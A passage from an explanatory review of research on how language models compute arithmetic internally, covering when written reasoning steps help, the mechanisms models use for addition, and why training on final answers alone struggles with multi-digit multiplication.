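It isn't known how much of the jump came from a deeper network and how much from training. The newsletter Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", with some layers repeated. If so, comparisons with earlier models partly reflect a difference in design. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing out steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text.

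### Where written steps add little

On some questions, models gain almost nothing from writing out intermediate steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, about 95% of the gain from written steps came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

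Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested the same idea on three models from 2024 with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights, capping most direct answers at 32 tokens and answers with steps at 2,048. Writing out steps raised scores by 54 to 68 points on the GSM8K math word problems and the harder MATH problems. It raised them by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

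The next table groups the mathematics problems by the number of steps they need, for Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest of the three models. The step count comes from the calculations in the worked solutions for GSM8K, and is roughly approximated by the number of equations for MATH.

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
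| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Direct accuracy falls as problems require more steps, while accuracy with written steps barely changes. The lowest GSM8K figure is one correct answer out of 14, so it is imprecise, but the row above it covers 294 problems. Longer problems may also be harder in other ways, but if that were the main cause, we would expect accuracy with written steps to fall much more than it does.

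To see whether the models were remembering GSM8K answers, Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of the problems but changes the names and numbers. The accuracy gap between answering directly and writing out steps stayed about the same. The biggest model scored 9.5 points lower when answering directly and 3.6 points lower with steps, so it may have remembered some of the original answers. The two smaller models showed no such pattern.

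The small gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are harder to interpret. A factual question may need only one lookup, in which case writing out steps would not help. But the models already answered 82% to 95% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly without intermediate steps, which leaves little room for improvement, and Kurtulush points out that their training data very likely contained these widely copied questions.

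The number of steps at which direct answers start to fail also depends on the model. Without written steps, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 39.9% of the GSM8K problems. On GSM1k, a similar set of school math problems, GPT-5.5 solved 84% and Astra 97%. A developer who decided in 2024 which questions need written steps would now have to revise that decision.

### Where written steps do harm

People do worse at some tasks when they have to put their thinking into words, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested whether language models do too. Written reasoning made models worse at three of these tasks: judging whether new strings of letters follow the same hidden rules as a set of examples, recognising faces, and learning labels with exceptions. The largest drop was 36 points, but that figure compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing, with GPT-4o, a different model. Written reasoning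 didn't hurt the models on three other tasks where talking through the problem hurts people.

Kurtulush found one case in which reasoning first clearly lowered a model's score. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 74.4% when it wrote the code straight away and 45.7% when it reasoned first. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models gained 9.1 and 23.2 points from reasoning. He doesn't explain the drop, and notes that this wasn't really a test of direct answers, because a model can work things out during the up to 256 tokens it needs to write a function.

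Something is also wrong with the study's direct programming scores. For Qwen-2.5-32B, it reports direct HumanEval scores of 28.6%, 17.7% and 0% for exercises of increasing depth. Weighted by the number of exercises in each group, these average about 16%, but the overall direct score reported for the same model is 62.2%. The GSM8K and MATH figures pass the same check. The loss for the 7-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does harm.

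### Skipping the draft is not answering directly

Models trained to reason usually write a long draft first, often hidden from the user, in which they try ideas and check them. They then write a reply, which for a mathematics problem normally includes a worked solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma and colleagues skipped the draft by filling it in advance with a statement that the thinking was finished and letting the model continue. This method, which they called NoThinking, often did better than the full procedure when both used the same number of tokens.

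The name can mislead, because after the empty draft the model still writes out a solution step by step before the answer. Asked for 47 × 36, it could write out the partial products before giving 1,692. The result is good evidence that much of a long draft is unnecessary, but it doesn't show how well the model would do if it had to answer straight away.

Any score for a model with "reasoning off" can cause the same confusion, because the switch usually removes the draft but the model can still write its working in the reply.

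## How does a model work out a sum in one pass?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing any steps. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two main parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other computes its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to carrying the 1 from the units to the tens, as people do on paper.

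### Tracing the two paths

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in a token's list of numbers and then adds something to the list. A neuron's activity can be hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons with 30 million units called features, only a few hundred of which are active on a typical token. To find out what a feature responds to, they gave Claude all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and looked at which ones activated the feature.

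For 36 + 59, the researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In the rough path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 feeds a feature for sums near 92. In the exact path, features for the last digits feed a feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature supports sums that end in 5. They call it a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in the addition table that children memorise.

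The model needs an intermediate stage like this because a single neuron can't detect a particular sum directly. A neuron adds up the contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a neuron were active whenever two digits add up to 5, and let u(a) and v(b) be the contributions from the first and second digit. Then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) are both above the threshold. Together they equal u(1) + v(3) plus u(2) + v(4), so at least one of these two totals must be above the threshold too. The neuron would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. One stage of neurons has to pick out particular pairs and a later stage has to combine the pairs that have the same sum, so even a simple sum needs a little serial depth.

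The imitation network reproduces Claude's layers imperfectly, so the researchers checked their account by changing features inside Claude itself. When they strongly suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the exact path shut down, the rough path barely changed, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the units. Suppressing the rough features did not affect the exact path. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The tests are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence about exactly how they combine.

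When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. It probably learned to give that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

### Numbers as waves

A model can use a number's last digit and rough size separately only if it stores the number in a suitable form. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for that form in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and compared the internal lists it produced for them. As the number increased, part of the list changed in waves that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Researchers call these waves Fourier features, after the mathematics that splits a signal into waves.

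Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the list for a number a, for numbers up to 99, as a fixed matrix multiplied by

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This has nine entries: one that grows with a, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. As a increases, each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle while the first entry keeps rising, tracing a helix, like a spiral staircase.

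Each circle works like a clock face with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. To add them, the model turns the hand from 6 by another 9 hours, which takes it past 0 and on to 5. In degrees, an hour is 36°, so the two numbers are at 216° and 324°, and their total of 540° points the same way as 180°, the position of 5. The other clocks work in the same way:

| Hours on the clock | 36 points to | 59 points to | Turning one by the other gives | What this fixes about the answer |
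|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | it is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | it is about 95 |

A network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, but it could add the angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For 216° and 324°, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

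The 100-hour clock would be unreliable on its own, because an hour on it is only 3.6° and a small error moves the answer by several units. An hour on the ten-hour clock is ten times as wide, but 95 and 85 share a position on it. To test addition without the clocks, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 and added numbers along it. The line fitted very closely (R² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

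In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the helices of the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for each possible answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the state for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, copying the real state raised the score by 8.34. A state rebuilt from the nine-entry helix raised it by 7.21, a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. On some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the general summary worked better than the helix.

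GPT-J's mistakes also fit the clock account. It gets 19.5% of the sums wrong, and when its wrong answer is a number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they would be if the model were forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the errors arise in the last stage, where the scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and so also favour the numbers 10 above and below the right one.

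They could not find the step in which GPT-J combines two helices into a third, so the trigonometric identity is their guess at how it does this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the sum explained less of the answer. They suspect that this model uses other methods as well.

Wave-like number representations seem to be very common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports them in six models from three families, for numbers in ordinary sentences. But finding the waves doesn't show that a model can use them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in every system they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

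Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens, and trained probes to read a number's last digit from each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's probe scored 85 and the LSTM's was at chance, although the LSTM had the stronger period-10 wave. A wave only means that a network's representations of numbers ending in 5 differ on average from those of numbers ending in 6. If the representations also vary widely among numbers ending in 5, the groups overlap and a probe can't separate them. This is why the replacement tests in GPT-J matter more than the waves.

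### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons and reached a different description. One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons respond to an even first number, a remainder or a pattern of digits. No single neuron works out the answer, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

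For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the correct answers when the researchers replaced the activity of the other neurons in the later half of the network with averages. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the overlap between the problems that activated it and the problems the rule covers was above 0.6. The researchers also wrote the list of rules themselves, and they point out that people may read their own patterns into a network.

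Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence. Silencing all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on problems covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several rules support the answer to each problem. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

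The problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. The rules gave less total support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong, which may partly explain the errors, but the difference was small.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The clock account predicts that one formula describes all numbers and that mistakes tend to be off by 10. The heuristics account predicts that damaging one rule lowers accuracy mainly on the problems that rule covers. Experiments supported both sets of predictions, including in two models that both teams studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

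The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the helix describes how a model stores numbers and the rules describe what its neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that responds when the ten-hour clock points near 5 implements a rule about last digits. The rules may also explain how the model combines two numbers into a sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. Nikankin and colleagues treat Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism.

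Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form a single procedure. Anthropic's traces include features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves describe poorly, and the helix explained less in Llama 3.1 8B. Models of this size seem most likely to store numbers as waves and combine them using a large mixture of rules.

*Modular Arithmetic* offers a view in between, identifying separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers ran 347 + 231, which makes 578, and copied in the activity of the units group from 261 + 512, which makes 773. The model answered 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B they worked in 15% to 34% of cases, so these groups are probably only part of the mechanism.

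The separate group for units matches the exact path in Claude, but the separate groups for tens and hundreds don't match its rough path, which estimates the size of the whole sum at once. The main tests also used sums without carries, where the digits are independent anyway, although a further experiment found the same mechanism in sums with carries.

### Memory or calculation?

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most of them have probably appeared many times in the training text of large models. A correct answer to 36 + 59 therefore doesn't show that the model calculated it. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit their helix to 80% of the numbers and found that it still worked for the other 20%. That makes the formula more credible, but all of these numbers had presumably appeared in GPT-J's training data.

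Long numbers make a better test, because the training data can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sums of two 15-digit numbers. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on random numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Even the models that wrote out little or no reasoning were excellent at addition. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the closed models used them. Lee and colleagues' small network had no calculator, yet it could add numbers that were missing from its training data.

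Anthropic's researchers found more evidence of calculation by looking at where Claude's feature for 6 + 9 was active. One place was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If Claude had only memorized the text "36 + 59 = 95", we would not expect it to use the same feature for a citation.

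Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this more systematically in three Llama models. They wrote the same problems as equations, as Python code and as word problems, and found a small set of neurons important for all three. They then took problems that a model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Some of that is expected, since the copied activity already contains the right answer. But the result does mean that the neurons work the same way in both forms, and that the original failure began before the numbers reached them.

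The models seem to remember pieces of sums. Claude's feature for 6 + 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, and 55 such features would cover every pair of last digits. People also rely on remembered single-digit facts, though they combine them differently. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that their models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. The tests on long numbers suggest that a model can use the pieces to work out sums well beyond those it has seen.

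### Which layers and positions do the work

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little of a network a sum needs. They gave Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, sums of three numbers such as 42 + 20 + 15. After the first 15 layers, they replaced the state of each token with its average over many other sums that had the same number in the same place. The state for 42 still showed that the token was 42 and part of a sum, but contained no information about the other two numbers. This hardly affected the answers, so the model had not begun to add by that point.

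The last token then needs only two layers to collect the three numbers. The researchers stopped it from reading any other number in the remaining 15 layers, and the reduced network still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. Each layer has 32 attention units called heads, and five of the 64 heads in the two collecting layers were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5%. The right answer becomes clearly readable at the last token around layer 24.

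The model doesn't seem to add the first two numbers early, store the result and add the third later, although it could. Nearly half of its layers take no part in the calculation itself. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training to predict the next token does little to make a model compute intermediate results at earlier positions. The older models GPT-J and Pythia work in a similar but less clear-cut way, moving the numbers earlier and over more layers.

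The reduced network fails almost completely on word problems and Python code, which the full model answers correctly more than 99% of the time. Naganna and colleagues found that the model uses the same neurons for all three forms, so the difference probably lies in how the model finds the numbers and moves them to the last token. Both studies used models that represent each number up to 999 as one token, and a model that writes numbers digit by digit may divide the computation differently.

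### Why parallel paths suit sums better than chains

Addition is unusually easy to split up. On a clock face, the position of a sum depends only on the positions of the numbers, and the order of adding doesn't matter. Kreitner and colleagues show that when number codes are built from waves, multiplying the codes of two numbers component by component gives the code of their sum, with no carrying. All the clock positions can therefore be computed at once, and a third number adds hardly any depth, which may be why Llama-3-8B gets 99.4% of the three-number sums right. They also show that multiplication has no such shortcut, because each component of the product depends on many components of both factors. Waves may still be useful for storing the digits, and Bai, Pres and colleagues found them in a small network that had learned to multiply (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025).

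Sums of many numbers are harder, at least for models that write their answers from left to right. Baeumel and colleagues argue that such models look only one digit ahead to decide whether a carry is coming. With two numbers, this can fail only if the next pair of digits adds up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and about three times in ten the next column alone isn't enough to determine it.

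In a chain such as ((5 + 3) × 7) − 4, each operation needs the result of the previous one. If a rough path places 5 + 3 within 3 of the right value, the last digit is enough to identify the exact sum. Multiplying by 7 widens the uncertainty to 21 either way, and several numbers in that range have the right last digit. Last digits are also not enough when the chain contains whole-number division, as the chains of Baherwani and colleagues do. For example, 36 and 16 both end in 6, but dividing them by 4 gives 9 and 4. So the model has to combine its paths into an exact result before it can start the next operation, and this takes layers each time.

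Claude 3.5 Haiku can work out a short chain of operations in one pass. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it answers 27. The trace shows that its features for 4 + 5 push towards 9 as the answer and, when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, also pass the 9 on to that step. Llama-3-8B begins a sum only about halfway through its layers, which would leave little room for many such steps. GPT-5.5 answers nearly all chains of five to seven operations directly. None of these studies looked inside a model that strong, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 fits more of the same steps into one pass or uses a different method.

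## Why does training on final answers fail for long multiplication?

A small network trained only on multiplication problems and their answers usually learns the digits at both ends of the answer but gets stuck on the middle ones, each of which depends on most of the digits in both numbers. But several groups have trained networks on answers alone to multiply four-digit numbers well, by writing the problems differently, mixing in easier ones or using a larger network. They don't agree on why these changes work.

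### 1234 × 5678, column by column

Long multiplication adds up the sixteen digit products by place value. Number the places from the right, starting at 0, so that 1234 has the digits a₀ = 4, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 1, and 5678 has b₀ = 8, b₁ = 7, b₂ = 6 and b₃ = 5. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ belongs in place i + j. For example, 3 tens times 6 hundreds makes 18 thousands, which go in place 3. Bai and colleagues describe the calculation for each place k in this way:

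- Column sum: Sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k
- Running sum: Tₖ = Sₖ + Cₖ₋₁
- Digit of the answer: Tₖ mod 10
- Carry: Cₖ = Tₖ / 10, rounded down

No carry enters place 0. For 1234 × 5678, the formulas give:

| Place | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
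| 2 | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits form 7,006,652. The fourth digit from the right, the 6 in place 3, depends on the four products in its own column and the carry from place 2. That carry depends on the three products in place 2 and the carry from place 1, and so on down to 4 × 8. The 6 therefore depends on 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, or ten, of the sixteen digit products. The three digits to its left depend on 13, 15 and all 16.

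A model could try to estimate the higher digits from the left instead, but the estimate would have to be very accurate. For example, if one four-digit number starts with 12 and the other with 56, their product can be anywhere from 1,200 × 5,600 = 6,720,000 to just under 1,300 × 5,700 = 7,410,000, so the first two digits of each number don't determine whether the answer begins with 6 or 7. Working from either end helps least with the middle digits.

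The digits that the model has already written help it less in multiplication than in adding two numbers, where the carry is only ever 0 or 1. In four-digit products the carry can reach about 30. A model that writes the units first has already written 2, 5 and 6 when it reaches place 3. The 6 shows only that the last running sum ended in 6, so it could have been 6, 16, 26 and so on, each with a different carry. The model would also need a rough estimate of the sum to know that it was 66.

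### The same network at 1% and at 100%

Bai and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads in each, on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers and tested it on 1,000 others. They reversed the digits of both the question and the answer, so for 1234 × 5678 the model would see 4321 and 8765 and have to write 25660070. (The answer always has eight digits, so this one ends in a zero.)

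When the network trained on answers alone, it got at most about 1% of the products right. It did no better on the products it had trained on, so it hadn't memorised them either. Training for 60 passes over the data instead of 13 made no difference, and neither did using a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads in each.

The researchers then trained the two-layer network with implicit chain of thought, following *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). Once they had removed all the written steps from its training data, the network got 100% of the test products right. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers directly, but training on answers alone didn't find weights that do it.

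The answer-only network got about 81% of the individual digits right. It learned places 0 and 1 first, then place 7, and eventually place 2, but it never learned places 3 to 6. For 1234 × 5678, it could be expected to produce the 652 at the end but not the 7,006 before it. Once it had learned the outer digits, only the middle ones were left for training to correct, yet their loss stopped falling. The 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

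Qiu, Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the middle digits in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024). Their one-layer network learned to predict the last digit of five-digit products perfectly and the first with 91% accuracy, but it got the middle digits right only about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They also tested it on multipliers such as 50,002, whose middle digits are all zero, so the two rows of the written calculation overlap in only two places. Accuracy fell to 40% and 29% in those places and stayed at 85% or above everywhere else. So the network could multiply by a single digit and handle most of the carries, but it could not add several products in the same place.

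Networks learn the middle digits of the answer last even when there are no rows of partial products to add. In *Shattered Compositionality*, networks that multiplied a 40-digit number by a single digit learned the answer from both ends inwards. This also happened when they had to write the digits in a scrambled order.

### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues compared how the two networks work internally. In one test, they changed a single digit of the question and measured how much the scores for each digit of the answer moved. In the successful network, the question's digits affected the answer digits they should, but in the answer-only network some of the effects on the middle of the answer were missing.

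They also trained probes to read the running sum out of the second layer just before the network wrote the corresponding digit. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network than on the answer-only network, which apparently never computed a good running sum for the middle places.

In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer copies information from just two digits, one from each number. The network does this at many positions in the text, so it has stored most of the digit pairs by the time it starts to answer. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed to compute the next digit of the answer.

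For the hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678, the network needs 2×8, 3×7 and 4×6 from that column, and 3×8, 4×7 and 4×8 for the carry. While it processes the 8 of the second number, heads in the first layer pick up the 2 and the 8. At the 6, one head picks up the 3 and the 7, and another picks up the 4 and the 6. At the first digit of the answer, the heads pick up the 3 and the 8, and the 4 and the 7. The second layer then reads these positions when it predicts the hundreds digit. It is less clear where the network gets 4×8, which matters less because it affects the hundreds digit only through carries.

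Strictly speaking, a head doesn't store the product. It stores a weighted mixture of the lists of numbers that represent the two digits,

αA + (1 − α)B,

where A stands for the first digit, B for the second and α for the share of attention on the first. The mixture is different for each pair of digits, so later neurons can treat it as the product. The successful network also stores its digits as waves, while the answer-only network shows no obvious pattern.

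### Training the network to predict the running sum

If the answer-only network fails because it lacks the running sum, it should help to train it to produce one. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear formula to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum at each of the eight places of the answer. For 1234 × 5678, the targets are 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and 0. The total loss becomes

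L = (loss on the answer) + λ × (average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²),

where the average covers both heads and all eight places, and λ sets how much the second part counts.

The two-layer network then learned four-digit multiplication with 99% accuracy, without ever seeing or writing a step as text. It again learned the outer digits first, but this time it also learned the middle ones, ending with the sixth digit from the right. The network's attention heads worked much like those of the network trained with written steps, except that one head covered all the digits it needed at once.

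This confirms that two layers are enough, and that a network with the running sum can do the rest. It is weaker evidence about why the original training failed. The running sum is the whole calculation apart from reading off its last digit, so a network trained to produce it would get past almost any earlier obstacle. The network is also no longer trained on answers alone, because it receives the intermediate results as targets. The researchers acknowledge that this remedy is specific to multiplication and hope someone will find a more general one.

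### Is the difficulty in the line of text?

Bai and colleagues argue that training fails because digits of the answer depend on digits far away in the text, and ordinary training doesn't lead the network to learn these long-range dependencies. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disagrees. A child who multiplies on paper only works with neighbouring digits. In Wei's view, the long distances appear because researchers write the problem as a line of text and give it to a model that must solve it in a fixed number of steps.

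Wei's demonstration uses binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j starts with the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other. A rule then updates every cell repeatedly, using only its immediate neighbours. Each update moves the numbers one cell diagonally towards the first column, where those with the same place value add up. A cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and carries the rest to the next place. For 5 × 7, the first column shows 35 in binary after six updates.

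A network with only 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits and made no mistakes in the tests.

The 321-weight network had three advantages over the networks of Bai and colleagues. Its grid already contains every digit product, arranged so that a simple movement brings together the ones that belong to the same place, whereas the two-layer transformer needed its first layer to find the digit pairs for each place. It was also trained on grid states paired with the correct next state, so it learned from individual steps and not from final answers. Finally, it could apply its rule as often as necessary, up to 4,106 times for the longest numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each digit it writes.

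Wei also gave the grid to five other networks, including three small transformers. All of them learned to predict a single update perfectly, but they failed when they had to apply it repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. A better layout was therefore not enough for these transformers. Wei accepts this and treats the layout and the type of network as a single choice. Wei's test also differs from that of Bai and colleagues, who asked for products of the same size as in training.

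The grid doesn't remove the dependencies. If the last digit of 1234 goes up by one, the product changes from 7,006,652 to 7,012,330, and five of its seven digits are different. On the grid, the influence of that last digit travels one cell at a time, which Wei doesn't count as long-range, but it takes many steps.

Direct evidence supports a more modest version of Wei's claim, that how the problem is written matters a great deal. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products with answers only. They wrote the digits in the usual order and padded every answer to eight digits with leading zeros. The network got 1% of the test products right when the digits were directly next to each other, but three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78% when a space token separated the digits.

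These problems were still lines of text. The spaces also put the digits almost twice as far apart, which should have made the task harder if distance were the main obstacle.

The researchers suggest that the spaces help by giving the network extra positions for calculation. A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit of the answer must also predict the next digit. A space has no content, so its position is free for the calculation. Tests of the network's internal states fit this idea. The position of the space before a digit held the carry for that digit, stored as an angle on a ring, much like the clock faces in the previous section. For one middle digit, the researchers replaced the state at that position with the state from another product that had a different carry. In 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit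 that matched the new carry.

That experiment can't show whether the position holds the carry or the running sum, because the researchers only swapped states between products with nearly always the same column sum. For some other middle digits, the network first computed the carry at a neighbouring space. The remaining mistakes were mostly in the middle digits and almost always off by one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong.

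### Where the four-digit limit comes from

Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million weights, on 808,000 products with answers only. It got 29% of four-digit and 1% of five-digit products right. It did much better than the 12-layer network of Bai and colleagues, which had a tenth as many examples and no pretraining. Deng and colleagues wrote that standard training cannot solve problems beyond four-digit multiplication, but their results show that it didn't really solve four-digit problems either.

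Other groups have scored well above 29% on four-digit products, also with answers only. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) did so with a small model trained on numbers of two to four digits. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023), Yang, Ding and colleagues trained models called MathGLM on 50 million arithmetic expressions of many kinds. The models learned to work through longer calculations step by step, but to answer a single product such as 1234 × 7809 directly.

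The next table compares the results for ordinary answers, reversed answers (units first) and numbers padded with zeros.

| Study | Training examples | Format | Four-digit products right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 80,800, four digits | reversed | about 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 808,000, four digits | reversed | 29% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 1 million, up to four digits | padded | 1% |
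| Satariyan and colleagues | the same | padded, with spaces | 78–89% |
| *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | 300,000, one to five digits | ordinary | 8% |
| *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | the same | reversed | 28% |
| *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | the same | padded | 73% |
| *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | the same | padded and reversed | 100% |
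| *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* | two to four digits | standard | 80.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2 billion weights | 50 million, many kinds of arithmetic | ordinary | 94.9% |

*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* used 300,000 training problems in which each number was equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five digits, so only about 12,000 of them multiplied two four-digit numbers. With both changes to the format, that was enough for 100% accuracy, while the answer-only network of Bai and colleagues failed after 80,800 such problems. The networks are very different in size, but the easier problems probably helped.

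Qiu and colleagues tested this on five-digit products in a 2024 paper. They defined an easy example as one whose multiplier has at most one nonzero digit. Adding layers alone gave 1.6% accuracy, adding layers and reversing the answer's digits gave 8.7%, and adding layers and easy examples gave 64.9%. All three together gave 99.9%. Reversed answers or easy examples did not help a network with one layer.

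The 2024 paper's figure of 1.6% is the better guide to what extra layers do by themselves. The same group's follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), attributes 79.1% to extra layers alone. But the 2024 paper gives that figure for 12 layers, apparently with easy examples in the training data, and the follow-up doesn't mention the easy examples. The reported training was also very short, at 2,000 batches of 64 problems, so the experiment is worth repeating.

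Mixing easy problems with hard ones probably helps because some of the easy answers are intermediate results of the harder problems, even though the training data still contains only final answers. For example, 1234 × 8 = 9,872 is also the first row of the long multiplication of 1234 by 5678. A network that has learned to produce such rows only needs to learn to add them.

### The 95% model and the models of 2026

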